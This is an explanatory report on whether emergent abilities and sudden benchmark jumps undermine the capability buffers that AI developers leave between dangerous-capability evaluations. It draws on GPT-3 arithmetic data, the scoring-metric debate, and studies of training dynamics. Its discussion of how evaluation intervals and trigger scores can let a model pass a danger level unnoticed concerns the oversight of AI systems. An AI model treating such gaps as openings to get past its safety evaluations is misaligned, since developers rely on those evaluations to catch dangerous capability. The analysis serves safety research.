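# Emergent abilities and sudden benchmark jumps as evidence for sizing safety buffers between AI evaluations

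## What a capability buffer is and why sudden gains would threaten it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. The tests take time and money, so the companies run them at intervals. A capability buffer is the distance a company leaves between the test result at which it must act (the trigger level) and the capability at which a model would need stronger safeguards than it has (the danger level). Companies need this buffer because their models keep improving between tests. If a model improves by more than the buffer before the company tests it again, the company has overshot, meaning that it has a dangerous model without knowing it.

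How wide the buffer must be depends on how fast dangerous abilities can arrive. A modest margin gives warning if they build up gradually, but it may give none if they can go from absent to strong within a small increase in scale. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities can arrive that suddenly, and part of the dispute is whether the apparent jumps come from the models or from the way people score them.

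### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) estimates it for GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models, as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token of training text. The largest model has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is roughly 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. All eight models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their number of parameters.

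Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters in suitable proportions, and the formulas describing this, called scaling laws, have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore predict fairly well the loss of a model ten times larger before paying to train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) cited this predictability as a reason companies were willing to spend so much on larger models. The paper also noted that performance on a particular task can appear abruptly, at a scale nobody foresaw, while the overall loss continues to fall smoothly.

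The two observations are compatible because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Researchers can't tell from it whether a model can add two numbers or find a flaw in a program. To measure specific abilities like these, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A success curve plots the rate of success on a task against the logarithm of compute. Much of the argument about buffers is about the shape of these curves.

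Raw compute is an imperfect horizontal axis, though, because developers also find better methods. Effective compute corrects for this. If a new training method produces a model as good as the old method would have produced with four times the operations, effective compute has risen fourfold even though the number of operations has not changed. Developers use this unit to state both their buffers and their evaluation interval, which is the growth they allow between one evaluated checkpoint and the next. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or at the end of training, and an evaluated checkpoint is one that has gone through the dangerous-capability tests.

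### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Its success curve stays flat for a long stretch near the score of random guessing, then rises well above it.

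Addition in GPT-3 is a convenient example because Brown and colleagues published scores for every model in the family. They showed each model fifty solved problems and then asked it to solve a new one. The scores below give no credit for partly correct answers.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
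| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

Across the first six models, compute grows more than fiftyfold, but accuracy on three-digit addition stays below one percent. The seventh model uses less than twice the compute of the sixth and scores 8.4 percent. The eighth uses 13.6 times the compute of the seventh and scores 80.4 percent. Anyone extrapolating from the first six scores would have expected a much larger model to fail nearly every problem.

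Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases of this kind. On a benchmark that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, they placed the jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA, a Google model family. The same ability can therefore appear at different scales in different models, and they expected better data or training to lower the scale required.

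Another of their cases shows how a flat curve can mislead even the people who built the model. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that could take in text from both directions. Google then scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, using a little under nine times the compute, and performance rose clearly above chance.

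These curves may make gains look more sudden than they are. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) pointed out that with about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a fast but smooth rise can look like a break. The GPT-3 table has this weakness where it matters most, because OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that scoring that counts only fully correct answers may hide gradual gains, though they thought this could explain only part of the pattern.

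### The buffer in Anthropic's first policy

The idea of tying AI development to such tests took shape in 2023. That September, the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which says a developer should commit to naming the capabilities its current safeguards could not contain, testing for early signs of them, and pausing if those capabilities arrive before better safeguards do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 19, was an early attempt to quantify the testing.

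Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Anthropic set the threshold for the second condition at 50 percent aggregate success on a list of tasks. Level 3 required security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone could use to run it. The timing of tests matters even for a model the company never releases, because dangerous weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them.

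Anthropic gave practical reasons why a developer might overshoot. Companies train models in discrete sizes, testing a model halfway through training is awkward, and a serious evaluation can be slow because it may require further training of the model to bring out its best performance. Its remedy was to set the tests to trigger below the level of real concern and to repeat them on a schedule:

- after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including one that falls in the middle of a training run;
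- every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements.

Anthropic wrote that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer, so the figure was a design target for the tests and still had to be checked against how models actually improve.

The three-month clock was needed because a model can get better at a task without another large training run. GPT-3 again gives a simple example of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. With no additional training, the 175-billion-parameter model solved 34.2 percent of three-digit additions with no solved examples in its prompt, 65.5 percent with one, and 80.4 percent with fifty.

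If a test triggered and the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and work out how close the model was to the danger level. If it found that the test had triggered too early, with a buffer wider than sixfold, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic promised to immediately lock down access to the weights, convene its senior leadership to decide whether to delete them, and then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

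### How the interval limits the buffer

The worst case explains the relation between the two numbers. Suppose a developer sets the trigger at the capability that a model reaches with 1 unit of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the danger level is at 6 units. A model tested at 0.99 units falls just short of the trigger, so training continues. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 3.96 units. By then the model has almost four times the effective compute at which the trigger was set, and no earlier test has given the developer a reason to stop.

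What remains is the distance from about 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5. Anthropic said that it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran, and this factor is the room it has for that. In general, if I is the interval, G the growth in effective compute while the tests are under way, and B the buffer, the developer needs

I × G ≤ B.

Anthropic's figures give 4 × 1.5 = 6. A buffer equal to the interval is enough for a developer that stops training during every round of tests, because then G = 1, but a developer that keeps training during tests needs a larger one.

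The factor of 1.5 can be converted into a time limit for testing. Within a single training run on a fixed set of chips, with methods unchanged, compute accumulates at a steady rate. Going from 1 unit to 4 takes three units of time and going from 4 to 6 takes two, so the tests may last up to two-thirds as long as the stretch of training before them. If effective compute instead grows exponentially, as it might over a series of models, the same factor covers only about 29 percent of the time between tests, so a schedule that leaves enough time for testing in the middle of one run can leave too little across several generations.

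The worst case is also not typical. A model may cross the trigger shortly before a scheduled test, leaving nearly the whole sixfold distance. But the developer does not choose when the crossing happens, so a safety margin has to hold even in the worst case.

### The other early figures

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its buffer was the same size. The warning tests were meant to be ones that a model would confidently pass before it came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability. An interval of 6 and a buffer of 6 give G = 1 in the inequality, so a model just under the trigger at one test would reach the danger level as the next test began. Google would then have to halt training during the tests or set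 the trigger further from the danger level than its stated minimum.

According to a footnote in the framework, 6x is very roughly a 2 to 2.5-fold increase in model size. The upper end makes sense if a developer enlarges the model and its training data by the same factor. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so multiplying both by the square root of six, about 2.45, multiplies compute by six. In the GPT-3 family, where the amount of training data stayed constant, 6x would have meant a model six times as large.

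OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, had the shortest interval between tests. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. It did not specify a numerical buffer. If effective compute doubled between tests, and the same allowance of 1.5 were made for training that continues during testing, the buffer would have to be at least threefold to satisfy the inequality.

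| Developer | Interval in effective compute | Other occasion for testing | Stated buffer | Growth allowed during tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | every 3 months | 6x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | major algorithmic breakthrough | none in numbers | cannot be calculated |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x | every 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x, or 3 months | none |

OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than the margin the others used. Its restrictions applied when a model reached a risk level or when the company forecast that one would. In a scenario it wrote to illustrate the process, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the top level of cyber risk within six months. The company then halts that model's development until safeguards are in place. Such a forecast can serve the same purpose as a buffer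 if it is accurate.

Shorter intervals require more rounds of slow, expensive tests. As effective compute grows a hundredfold, a developer that tests after every 6x increase completes two rounds, compared with three at 4x and six at 2x. Anthropic expected to test more often later, suggesting that models at higher safety levels might warrant tests after every doubling.

None of these numbers describes current practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta, version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is no longer in force, and later revisions dropped the 6x buffer. The numbers are still useful because they are explicit enough to check.

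### What a buffer in compute takes for granted

Soon after Anthropic published its policy, Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, which had advised the company, invited outsiders to criticize specific parts of it. One argument she hoped to see was that 4x intervals are too large and that a developer "could blow past the intended capability limits". The arithmetic above cannot settle this, because it guarantees a test between the trigger level and the danger level only if the trigger is in fact 6x below the danger. Measuring effective compute alone cannot establish that. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by measures such as loss on a test set, which falls smoothly, but the dangerous ability may not rise smoothly with it.

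Suppose the danger level were 80 percent on three-digit addition, which the GPT-3 family reaches at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A sixfold buffer puts the trigger at about 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, where OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model. A trigger score of 5 percent would have been reached in time, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 percent with 13.6 times less compute than the largest one. These data don't show how much warning a trigger score of 50 percent would have given. If an ability stayed below one percent until compute was within a factor of two of the danger level, no score on the task itself could serve as a trigger for a sixfold buffer, because any threshold low enough to be reached in time would also be reached by models that were nowhere near dangerous.

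An easier task can give early warning of a sudden gain. The 13-billion-parameter model already scored 55.5 percent on two-digit addition when its score on three-digit addition had barely begun to rise. Anthropic followed a similar idea when it described its tests as conservative warning signs and allowed for stages of increasing difficulty. The order in which skills build on each other is much less clear for a cyberattack or a weapons project than for arithmetic, and METR (2024) listed uncertainty about which capabilities a harmful activity requires among the obstacles to good tests. METR also saw an advantage in a continuous score, which gives partial credit, because a developer could state its buffer in that score and forecast how the score would change. In 2023, METR had conceded that nobody could be sure of building measures that reliably catch early signs without constant false alarms.

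So a 6x buffer protects a developer only if some test can distinguish partial success from failure in a model with at least six times less effective compute than the danger level. Whether real success curves rise that early is an empirical question, and the first step in answering it is to determine how much of a jump like the one in three-digit addition reflects a change in the model itself.

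## Testing whether a jump comes from the way a task is scored

Models can improve steadily as they get larger even when their benchmark scores stay near zero and then jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps occur because researchers chose scoring methods that give small models no credit for partial progress. If this is true of a dangerous ability, a developer could see the ability growing well before the usual score rises.

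### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. That probability, p, is therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

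and it rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the answer to a problem is L tokens long and the evaluator counts it only if every token is correct, a rule called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

A continuous score behaves differently. Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly

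edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

which is a straight-line function of p and so changes as smoothly as p does.

In this hypothetical example, a model adds two four-digit numbers to get a five-digit answer, writing one digit per token. The loss per digit is 1.6 at ten million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size, so α is about −0.3. These figures are invented, but the formulas determine every column after the second.

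| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that one digit is correct | Five-digit answer fully correct | Ten-digit answer fully correct | Wrong digits out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.5 |

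The two smallest models appear equally incapable of producing the five-digit sum when scored by exact match, but edit distance shows that the second makes far fewer mistakes than the first.

The column for ten-digit answers contains the same numbers as the five-digit column, one row lower. Under the power law, multiplying the answer length by some factor always shifts the success curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. On these assumptions, success on a long task rises no more suddenly than on a short one, but the rise starts at a larger model size. A developer whose models are all below that size sees a flat line.

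Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration and said their argument did not need that exact form. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but found that treating them as independent gave curves resembling the published ones.

Long answers cannot be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold, because a model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49 to 51 percent turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, would improve only from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better), because for a two-option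 question it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. At the time, OpenAI offered public access to four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

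On larger test sets still scored by exact match, every model performed above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

Because the outputs stayed the same, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two sets of curves. The evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth is weaker. The researchers tested four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a sharp bend within that 26-fold gap would not have shown up.

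The formula p^L can also be applied to OpenAI's published GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition, which cover eight model sizes. If the answer has three digits, the cube root of the accuracy estimates the chance of getting one digit right. It is 11 percent for the smallest model, 21 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. The jump is much smaller on this scale, but it doesn't disappear. The per-digit figure roughly doubled over the first fiftyfold increase in compute, then doubled again with less than twice the compute. The estimate is crude, since many of the sums have four digits and GPT-3 often handles several digits as one token, but it is a reason not to assume that a continuous score will always remove a jump.

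The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The reasoning was that if the models themselves change abruptly, the change should show up under any reasonable metric. The test looked for jumps using an emergence score, which divides the total range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighboring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). The score is high when results stay flat and then leap, and low when they improve in equal steps. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labeled by hand, 4 of the 39 did, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

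That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends on how many tasks use each metric. If contributors mostly chose exact match and multiple choice, most jumps would occur under those two metrics even if scoring did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up on LaMDA. They took tasks on which the model family jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

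"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that searching BIG-Bench for jumps will turn up some by chance, because the search covers at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Those figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough to produce a few chance jumps.

For the third test, the researchers tried to create emergence in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit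 only when a network labeled every image in a short sequence correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score can cause a jump, but an evaluator still has to check whether it did so in a particular language model.

### What the authors claimed

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they said they were not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the published version, they also accepted that their explanation could be true of some abilities and a rival one, in which the scaling law itself has breaks, true of others.

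Some of the publicity went further. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't establish that, because the researchers rescored abilities that others had already noticed in existing models and did not forecast a new ability in a larger one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. A developer sizing a buffer needs those predictions.

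### Checking a reported jump

The paper names three causes of apparent jumps: a score that makes steady improvement look sudden, too few test items to measure small models, and too few large models. An evaluator can check for each cause, and the results have different consequences for a buffer.

Rescoring is the easiest check if the evaluator has kept the model's outputs and, ideally, the probabilities behind them. The evaluator can score written answers by edit distance or by the probability assigned to the full correct answer, multiple-choice questions by Brier score, and longer tasks by the number of steps completed. If the new curve rises steadily where the old one was flat, the old score missed gradual progress, and the developer could use the new score as an earlier trigger. If both curves turn upward at the same scale, scoring does not explain the jump. Wei's *Common arguments regarding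 emergent abilities* gives examples of such tasks from BIG-Bench.

More test items help when the score is zero or close to it. If a model's true success rate is a, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − a)^n, so an evaluator needs about 3/a attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. In the invented example, the smallest model would need about 9,000 five-digit sums and the next one about 160. Both would probably score zero on a test of 20 sums. Sums are easy to generate, but an elaborate hacking exercise may take weeks to build. A developer with 20 such exercises and one attempt at each can't record a score between zero and 5 percent, so they can learn little from a run of zeros about how far the model is from succeeding.

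The remaining check is to test models between the last low score and the first high one. These can be smaller models trained for the purpose or checkpoints from a single run, though a half-trained large model is not equivalent to a finished smaller one. Wei accepted that the curve would probably look smooth with enough models, since one extra parameter will not take a model from chance to 90 percent, but he replied that the low part would still be flat and that extending a flat line does not predict a rise. He wrote that some behaviors are unpredictable even from models with half the compute, whereas OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute. A developer can explain a jump by training intermediate models afterwards, but to get a warning of it, the developer must test them before training the larger model, which means choosing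 a shorter evaluation interval.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, added further checks, including scoring easy and hard items separately. Suppose half of a test is easy and half hard. As models grow, accuracy on the easy half falls from 60 to 50 to 40 percent while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent. The overall score stays at 35 percent. If accuracy on the easy half then recovers, the overall score jumps, even though accuracy on the hard half had been improving all along. Zhao also recommended varying the prompt and removing the solved examples from it, since an apparent gain in ability at the task may be a gain in learning from examples. A developer whose trigger is an average over mixed tasks should run these checks before taking a flat score to mean that abilities aren't changing.

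### When harm depends on finishing the task

After running these checks, a developer still has to decide which score to care about. Wei's main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues was that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thought giving it partial credit was arbitrary and didn't help much in judging whether the model can add. Partial credit based on edit distance can be arbitrary, since 37 and 98 are both one digit away from 38.

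The computer scientist Boaz Barak extended this reply to longer tasks in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost certain. Barak accepted that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric, but denied that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, are chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the rest.

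Many of the dangerous tasks that developers test for consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 20 steps and that a model is equally likely to succeed at each. At 80 percent per step, it completes about 1 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent it completes 12 percent, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 98 percent 67 percent. An evaluator who tracked only the average success per step would see a modest rise from 90 to 98 percent, while the completion rate grew more than fivefold. If the harm comes from completed break-ins, the developer should define the danger level by the completion rate. A smooth curve for individual steps is not enough to justify a small buffer, because the developer can't tell from it how soon the completion rate will become dangerous.

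The completion rate per attempt can also understate the danger. An attacker who can try 100 times and needs to succeed once has about a 69 percent chance with the model that completes only about 1 percent of its attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody stops them. A skilled person might also step in wherever the model gets stuck, which would make even partial success harmful. Someone with only one chance, or whose failures would attract the police, gets much less from the same model. The right score therefore depends on who would use the model and how. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgments have thresholds.

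### When a continuous score gives usable warning

Wei agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one. In the 20-step task, a developer can make that prediction because it knows what the steps are and how they combine. Suppose the danger level is a completion rate of 50 percent. If the steps are equally hard and independent, a model reaches that level when its success rate per step is 96.6 percent, the twentieth root of one half. The developer could set its trigger at 90 percent per step, where the completion rate is still 12 percent.

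The calculation fails if one step is much harder than the rest. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on 19 steps and 1 percent of the time on the last averages 94.1 percent per step but finishes less than 1 percent of its attempts. A model with a 94.1 percent success rate on all 20 steps finishes about 30 percent. If the first model becomes as reliable on the last step as on the others, its average rises by about five points, while its completion rate rises from under 1 percent to 82 percent. A developer should therefore report each step separately and look for the one that causes most of the failures. Barak doubted that this is always possible, since people may not know how a complex task breaks down until a person or a model has solved it.

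A smooth average can also conceal a good deal of unpredictability on individual questions. The same three researchers and several others found this in a later study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent once they compared the probability with those of the other listed options, as any multiple-choice score does. Using the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, did not raise the share again.

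The score is hard to predict because it depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40 percent. It answers correctly if the remaining 60 percent is spread evenly over the other three options, but incorrectly if all of it is on one of them. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. These probabilities varied by orders of magnitude between models that gave the correct answer the same probability, and the fluctuations do not cancel out when the evaluator averages over many questions. A score can therefore be continuous, and even show no visible jumps, but still be a poor guide to how the next model will perform.

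Continuous scores have done better at the easier task of choosing between training datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a collection of models that researchers trained on 25 different bodies of text to study that choice. With scores based on the probability of the correct answer, results on several well-known benchmarks were more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute. But a developer who knows which of two datasets will produce the better model still does not know the scale at which a model will cross a danger level.

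The original argument's first assumption, that loss on each token follows a scaling law, is also open to question. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) note that the rest of the argument depends on it, and that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of individual token probabilities. The slides also list reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks, as an open question. The scaling laws in the 2023 paper describe how well models predict text, so a developer that gets much of its improvement from reinforcement learning can't assume they apply.

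Wei suggested checking whether a continuous score is good enough by using the accuracy and loss of several small models to predict the loss of a larger one, then converting that prediction into the larger model's exact-match accuracy. A developer can do the same with models it has already tested, hiding the results of the largest until it has made the prediction. Unless a continuous score has passed a test like this on tasks close to the dangerous one, the developer should size its buffer by the all-or-nothing curve and use the continuous score as an additional warning.

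## Testing whether a jump remains under a continuous score

Rescoring smooths out many reported jumps, but some remain. Researchers have found skills for which a continuous score stays near zero for much of a training run and then rises within a small fraction of it. They have also found that two models with the same size, data and training compute can learn a skill at very different times, or one may never learn it. Both findings matter to a developer that takes a low test score as a sign that danger is far off.

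### Sudden gains during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such gains in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

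Each task had one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt gave a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and the model had to supply the missing one. The other tasks were to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, to continue a numbered list, and to predict which of two people a sentence would name next. The researchers counted a skill as present once the model ranked the correct token first.

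All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten at 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though timing varied among runs of the same size. In the individual runs that the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Another 1,000 steps adds only 2 percent to the compute used so far at step 50,000 but doubles it at step 1,000, so an early jump may be much less sudden than it looks.

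Probability is a continuous score, but it can make steady progress look abrupt. If a model's loss on the correct token falls evenly from 10 to 5 to 0, the probability goes from 0.005 percent to 0.7 percent to 100 percent, and the first half of that progress is invisible on an ordinary graph. Graphing the loss is a stricter test of whether a jump remains. The strongest evidence from Pythia therefore comes from changes inside the models at the time of the jump.

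### What changes inside the network

Language models of this kind contain many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token, and these weights are its attention pattern. To copy a string, for example, a model needs some heads that attend to the previous token and others that locate earlier occurrences of the same token.

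Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy of a model that could not do a task and the first one that could. They ran the same prompt through both, then replaced the attention pattern of one head in the earlier copy with the pattern from the later copy. They tried this on every head and selected the 16 that raised the probability of the correct answer most. Replacing all 16 patterns at once gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's performance, with no further training.

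The earlier copy therefore already had nearly everything else it needed. This means a model can fail a test completely while lacking only a few attention patterns it needs to pass. Evaluators can't use the method for early warning, though, because they need the later copy to know which patterns to insert. The experiment is also narrow, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on a single prompt. When they compared different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads overlapped by 23 percent on average, which is well above the 5 percent expected by chance but far below what a single fixed mechanism would produce.

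Experiments on artificial data address the problem with probability graphs, because the loss itself drops suddenly in these experiments. In one task, a small network was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The overall loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell in steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had just found the three inputs for one output bit. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the correct inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version with eight relevant inputs per bit, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help and finished in under 1,000 with it.

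An earlier example of this kind of learning is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These heads look for a previous occurrence of the current phrase and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Language models form them within a short stretch of training, and their ability to learn from examples in the prompt improves sharply at the same time. Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported that year, differs because the network has already fitted its training examples when it suddenly starts to get new ones right. Before the jumps in the Pythia and artificial tasks, the models had not yet learned to make the predictions at all.

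### Why runs of the same size can differ

Most published scaling curves show one training run per size, so readers can't tell how much of a jump is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to find out. For an addition task, they trained 200 networks at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks getting most of the sums right and others almost none.

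In an invented example, each run either fails and scores zero, or succeeds and gets a score that rises with compute. These two clusters of scores can produce either a jump or a smooth curve.

| Training compute | Chance that a run succeeds | Score of a successful run | Average over all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 units | 25% | 45% | 11% | 0% |
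| 4 units | 45% | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| 8 units | 65% | 75% | 49% | 75% |
| 16 units | 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

If a researcher trains many models at each size, their average score rises steadily with size. Training only one model at each of the five sizes most often gives three zeros, then 75 and 90 percent. About once in 150 attempts, all five runs succeed and the scores climb evenly from 30 to 90 percent. The models in these cases differ only by luck. In Zhao and colleagues' addition networks, the most common score also jumped at a certain size, while the average, the share of successful runs and the scores of those runs mostly rose gradually.

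The smallest of these networks all failed, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. Successful runs became the majority only in larger networks. A developer that trains one model per size would therefore tend to overestimate the size at which an ability first appears.

The results still formed two clusters when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of each sum's correct answer. They chose the highest loss because errors are rare and an average over all 40-odd digits would have hidden them, so a different continuous score might have shown less of a split.

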